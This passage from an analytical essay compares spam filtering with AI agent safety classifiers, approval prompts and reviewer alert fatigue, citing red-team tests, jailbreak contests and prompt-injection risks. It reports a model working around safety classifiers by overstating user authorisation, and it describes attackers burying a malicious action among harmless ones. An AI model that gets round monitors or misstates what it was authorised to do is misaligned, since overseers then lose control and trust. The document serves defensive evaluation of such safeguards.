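But offsetting also protects honest authors. Graham found the word "click" in 79.7% of his spam, but also in 1.2% of his good mail. Blocking every message that contains it would lose 12 of every 1,000 good messages. Letting innocent words count in a message's favour avoids most of those losses. So a rule without exceptions is best kept for features that harmless content almost never has, or for harms serious enough to justify many false alarms.

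Anthropic made the second choice when it launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because people can make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. Honest biologists had their queries blocked too.

### Why spam scores stayed useful

Spam filters remained useful mainly because of the conditions in which people used them. The first was plentiful feedback, since anyone who opens a spam message can usually tell what it is and report it. But the user of an AI agent may never find out that a skill copied a password.

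Companies therefore have to look for feedback on agents. Anthropic has invited security researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It also asks its models to assess their own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. These assessments revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. But the 78% measures agreement between two models, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed.

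Spam filters could also learn from new messages within hours. AI companies can update their classifiers too. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that one jailbreak led the US government to put export controls on Fable 5, and that the model came back with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That is a good result against a known attack, but it doesn't show how well the classifier will handle the next one.

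Information about the sender also helped spam filters. Graham's filter learned from the server names and other technical details attached to each message, which spammers would have had to keep changing. SpamAssassin lets users list senders to welcome or block. A skill's publisher and code repository offer similar clues, though an attacker may be able to take over an abandoned repository. Prompt injection is harder to trace to its author, because the planted text can be on a reputable website that the user asked the agent to read.

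Most spam-filtering mistakes also do little harm and can be undone. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds, and users can search the spam folder for good mail. The SpamAssassin project advises against deleting flagged messages automatically, except perhaps those that score 15 or more, and suggests that internet providers raise the threshold from 5 to 8 or 10. When Cormack and Lynam ran the filter with the user's corrections, it flagged only six good messages, none of them a personal letter.

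False alarms about agents can also do little harm. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Missed dangers can be harder to undo, because nobody can make a leaked password secret again. Few of the actions in Anthropic's sample of tool calls appeared irreversible, but for actions that are, a company can't assume that a mistake will do little harm.

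Finally, spammers need to get many messages through. Graham estimated that at most 15 people in a million respond to spam, so a filter that stops 98.5% of it can put spammers out of business. Someone trying to steal one company's password needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of getting through, 200 attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success.

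### Testing auto mode against attacks

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo retested it on those attacks and on a set Anthropic had not seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

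The separate set is the better test. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original miss rate on this set was also 12%, then of every 1,000 attacks, about 60 that it used to miss still got through, along with about 18 that it used to catch, for a miss rate of about 7.8%. This is good evidence that the improvements also work on unfamiliar attacks, not just the ones Apollo shared.

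But the separate set contained the same attacks before and after the changes. In Dalvi's game, this is the stage after the classifier adapts and before the attacker responds. Anthropic also warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without it. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model. Attacks tuned against the system under test can succeed much more often. Du and colleagues roughly doubled the success rate against RATION on telecom tasks this way.

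### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

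*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the older design and three newer ones by paying people to attack them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
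| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest vulnerability rate, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is very little evidence. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The results therefore suggest an improvement over the older design, but can't show that the final version is more secure than the other two.

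Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% for the original classifiers to 0.05% for the final version. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third. The improvement in added compute is clearer, from 23.7% with the original classifiers to about 1% with the new system.

The final design offers some support for using a single score. For suspicious conversations, it combines the results of two detectors into one weighted score, and nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak. The score works well partly because the detectors tend to make different mistakes.

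However, the contest results may understate what determined attackers can do. For the design whose first check uses less computation, participants found no jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in nearly full detail. Experts outside the contest later found universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Such attempts are becoming easier. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons on the company's biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had lasted weeks or months. In Dalvi's game, a sender gives up when the changes take more effort than success is worth. If AI greatly reduces that effort, a classifier that once discouraged attackers may stop doing so, even if nobody has altered it.

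### Rewording a skill until it passes

Even well-meaning authors can make a score less reliable. If a directory rejects a developer's skill, the developer may edit it and scan it again until it passes. Some edits reduce the danger, such as removing access the skill doesn't need, but others change only the wording that the scanner flagged.

Some edits could make a skill worse. The developer of the vetting tool that scored 0 out of 100 could probably raise its score by deleting the example of credential-stealing code, but the tool would then be less useful for spotting such code. A scanner that penalises skills for disclosing their access also gives developers a reason to disclose less.

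A published threshold makes this more likely. Suppose a directory rejects skills that score above 50 on a scale where higher is more dangerous. At first, 500 skills score in the 40s and 10 of them (2%) are dangerous. Another 300 score above 50, and 60 of those (20%) are dangerous. After the directory announces the threshold, developers reword all 300 skills to score in the 40s, without changing what the skills do.

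The directory now has 800 skills in the 40s, of which 70 (8.75%) are dangerous. Its average score has improved and it no longer rejects any of these skills, but it contains just as many dangerous ones as before. A skill scoring in the 40s is now more than four times as likely to be dangerous as it used to be. Recalibrating the score would correct the percentage, but couldn't separate the 2% group from the 20% group again. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

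If more of the score depended on what a skill can access and what it does when it runs, developers could lower their scores mainly by making their skills safer. That would be better than keeping the threshold secret, which would make it harder for honest developers to know what to fix and wouldn't stop anyone from rescanning until a skill passed.

An AI agent can also influence its own score, because it writes the tool calls that a classifier judges. Anthropic monitored internal use of its model Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

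Even an agent that is only trying to finish its task may get a dangerous action approved by trying repeatedly. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed. If it instead proposed three equally dangerous versions, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each one, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through. In practice the classifier would probably judge similar actions similarly, so the true figure should be lower. Auto mode also limits attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

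## How false alarms and repeated prompts affect reviewers

People who review alarms soon learn how often an alarm is worth reading. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains why most alarms can be false even when the detector is very accurate. A small computer network might record 100,000 events a day, including two attacks. A detector that catches both attacks and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 raises about three alarms a day, and two of them are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 102 alarms a day, and only 2% are real.

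Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms long before that point. Research on power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false. In 2000, nobody had run such experiments on people who monitor computer networks.

The same calculation works for Claude Code's auto mode, using the error rates Anthropic published for each stage. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous.

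| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| False alarms | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions caught | 9 | 8 |
| Precision | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

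The base rate of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption. The full system's precision would be 2% if only one action in 10,000 were dangerous and 68% if 100 were. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions and could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but at the assumed base rate, precision would still be between about 15% and 19%. In Axelsson's network, too, when attacks are rare, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on how many attacks the detector catches.

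### How people treat approval prompts

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, then reported 97% in August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, someone who read every prompt and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%.

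Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some requests. But they often reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it seems dangerous. We therefore can't infer from this rate how many dangerous commands they approve.

Users' settings are better evidence that they don't find the prompts worth reading. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It also found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

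Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers can inspect finished code when it suits them, but a prompt interrupts other work, and the effects of a command may never appear in the code.

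Knowing about the dangers wasn't associated with closer review either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show what causes the difference, but it suggests that a company shouldn't expect general warnings about risk to make people read prompts more carefully.

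### A dangerous command among routine ones

To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

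| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, though people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

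The study has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Clearly dangerous commands are easier for auto mode to catch than commands whose danger depends on what the user agreed to. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

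These limits are unlikely to account for a gap of 800 commands to 6. The result is good evidence that people miss an obvious danger when it appears among routine prompts, but weaker evidence about an engineer approving a change to a live database they are responsible for. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

### Alarms in security operations centers

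Security operations centers, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, have had too many alarms for decades. Yang, Iyer and Wang collected 115 million network alerts from one center between 2018 and 2022, a period with 11 known successful attacks. That is more than 10 million alerts for each successful attack, although some of the other alerts may have been about attacks that failed.

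Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people at seven centers about their alarms. The 99% is one analyst's estimate. Many of these false positives were what analysts call benign triggers, where the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but the activity is legitimate. For example, one customer sold a fold-down table described as a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

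Many warnings about agents are probably benign triggers too, such as a warning about a force push that the user asked for. A more accurate force-push detector would raise just as many of these warnings, because the force pushes are real.

Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they distrusted alarms that came without an explanation. Some commercial products have secret detection rules and give only a one-sentence description, so the analyst has to search the raw network data to find out what happened. Analysts also wanted to know about the customer's business. One team had investigated a sudden absence of traffic before learning that the customer didn't work on Fridays.

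In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 47% said they used severity ratings to process alerts, and 58% said they used their knowledge of normal activity on the network. Both samples are small, and most of the interviewees worked in the UK and described their own habits. An earlier study found that analysts didn't consider false positives a serious problem. The two studies may disagree partly because analysts differ on whether a benign trigger counts as a false positive.

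In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations center (SOC) six cases built from alarms raised there. The analysts correctly judged whether the alarm was real 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause.

Four of the six alarms appear from their descriptions to have been false, so an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored about 67%, which makes the 83% less impressive. The low score for explanations matters because someone who dismisses an alarm for the wrong reason may dismiss a real attack that looks similar. Analysts had all the usual tools but said that some cases lacked information. The information was probably available but took too much work to find.

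### A number, a reason or a consequence

A risk score alone may not help reviewers much if they need to know why an alarm went off. Rajhans (2026) tested this in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation for an AI system's recommendation.

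| What the participant saw | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, shown as a bar or shading | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| A written reason of two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Reviewers did slightly better with the written reason alone than with the confidence display alone, but Rajhans doesn't report that difference as statistically significant. They did significantly better with both than with either one. Accuracy was 11 points higher when reviewers saw confidence along with a written reason than when they saw the reason alone, which is evidence against the view that numbers are useless to reviewers. The results also suggest that a product showing only a number leaves out something reviewers can use.

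Written reasons are also risky, because less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier to avoid a similar problem.

The experiment was small, with only 96 judgements for each type of explanation, and no group saw a recommendation without an explanation. The number was the AI system's confidence in its recommendation, so the results may not apply to a score for severity or expected loss. Rajhans also works for a company that sells security software.

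A second experiment, reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), tested approval prompts for AI agent actions that may seem acceptable alone but complete a harmful sequence. It compared a conventional prompt with one that added a log of events in order and another that presented the same facts in terms of their consequences.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
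|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
| With a log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) |
| With consequences | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts around consequences may have helped further, but the estimated benefit is about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests when they had more information, so part of the improvement could come from greater general caution.

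Even with the conventional prompt, participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks were different, but one likely reason is that half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to keep reading the prompts.

No published experiment appears to have shown some reviewers of agent actions a risk score and others a statement of what the action would do, then compared their decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes testing on 40 people whether better-designed confidence signals help analysts, but leaves the test for future work. For now, the best-supported choice is to show the facts behind a warning, with a score beside them if it helps the reviewer decide where to look first.

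### Fifty reviews for 10,000 actions

Reviewers have limited time, no matter how good the prompts are. Suppose, as before, that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and a reviewer can check 50.

If the company uses auto mode's first stage alone, it gets about 858 flagged actions. The first stage outputs only yes or no, so the reviewer cannot rank them. A random sample of 50 would include a dangerous action only about half the time. Adding the second stage reduces the flagged actions to about 48, of which about 8 are dangerous, and the reviewer can check them all.

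The second stage also uses fairly little compute, because only about 9% of actions reach it. It can't catch anything the first stage missed, so Anthropic tuned the first stage to block too much.

A score with many distinct values offers another way to choose the 50, because the reviewer can start at the top and stop when time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested this on eight sets of security alerts. Their score combines an alert's severity level with four other signs:

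- many alerts close together on the same machine or account
- several different types of alert close together
- a type of alert that rarely occurs
- alerts that don't follow a regular schedule, as those from automated tasks often do

The combined score had an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone and 0.87 for the best of the five signs alone. This supports the single-score view, since combining several kinds of evidence ranked alerts better than using any one kind. The score also needs no training data and very little computing. But most of the alerts came from test networks, and Uetz and colleagues did not measure whether the ranking made analysts less tired or helped them catch more attacks.

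Ranking works well when review can wait, as with a day's log of completed actions or a queue of new skills. It works less well for an agent waiting for permission, because nobody knows yet what the rest of the day's actions will score. The company then needs a threshold, which it may have to adjust as the reviewer's time runs out.

Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent all 125 actions for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

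An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the software sent 88% of harmless actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to have any chance.

These results follow from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, so they show what could happen, not how quickly real people tire. Anthropic's testers did much worse than the simulated reviewer from the start. If a reviewer stopped 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, they would stop about 0.5 of the 10 dangerous actions when shown all 858 first-stage flags, and about 1.4 when shown only the 48 actions that both stages flagged. A real reviewer might do better with the shorter list, where one in six flagged actions is dangerous, but would have to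 do far better to match the 8 that auto mode stops by blocking every flagged action.

### Sending the refusal back to the agent

Auto mode usually sends a refusal back to the agent, with a reason, instead of asking a person. If that refusal is a false alarm, the agent makes one extra attempt and nobody is interrupted.

Wu and colleagues, who built the approval system Caper, give an example in which a user asks an agent to update a database with the command "make migrate", which also deletes three tables. Caper detected during a trial run that the database had shrunk, undid the change and reported the problem to the agent. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the script that did the update, which left the tables intact.

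On the 102 tasks with a hidden danger, the agent safely completed 60.8% with Caper and 17.6% with no approver. Some of that gain comes from undoing the damage, so the gain doesn't measure how much the explanation helped. The timing of the decision also matters. Another system ran each command first, showed the agent what had changed and left it to reverse any harm. With that system, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper.

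Blocking more actions makes sense when each false alarm costs less, as with Cursor's classifier. In the example with 10,000 actions, auto mode's second stage prevents about 809 false alarms but misses about one more dangerous action. If each false alarm costs $5, the second stage saves money unless a missed dangerous action costs more than about $3,900. If a false alarm costs only 10 cents because the agent quickly finds another way, the break-even point falls to about $78. For an agent that can delete valuable data, blocking everything the first stage flags would then seem better.

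That calculation works only if the agent can usually find another way. When the user wants the blocked action, the agent has to ask, so the false alarm still interrupts the user. If auto mode blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would be back to approving each command by hand. At 0.4%, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 harmless actions.
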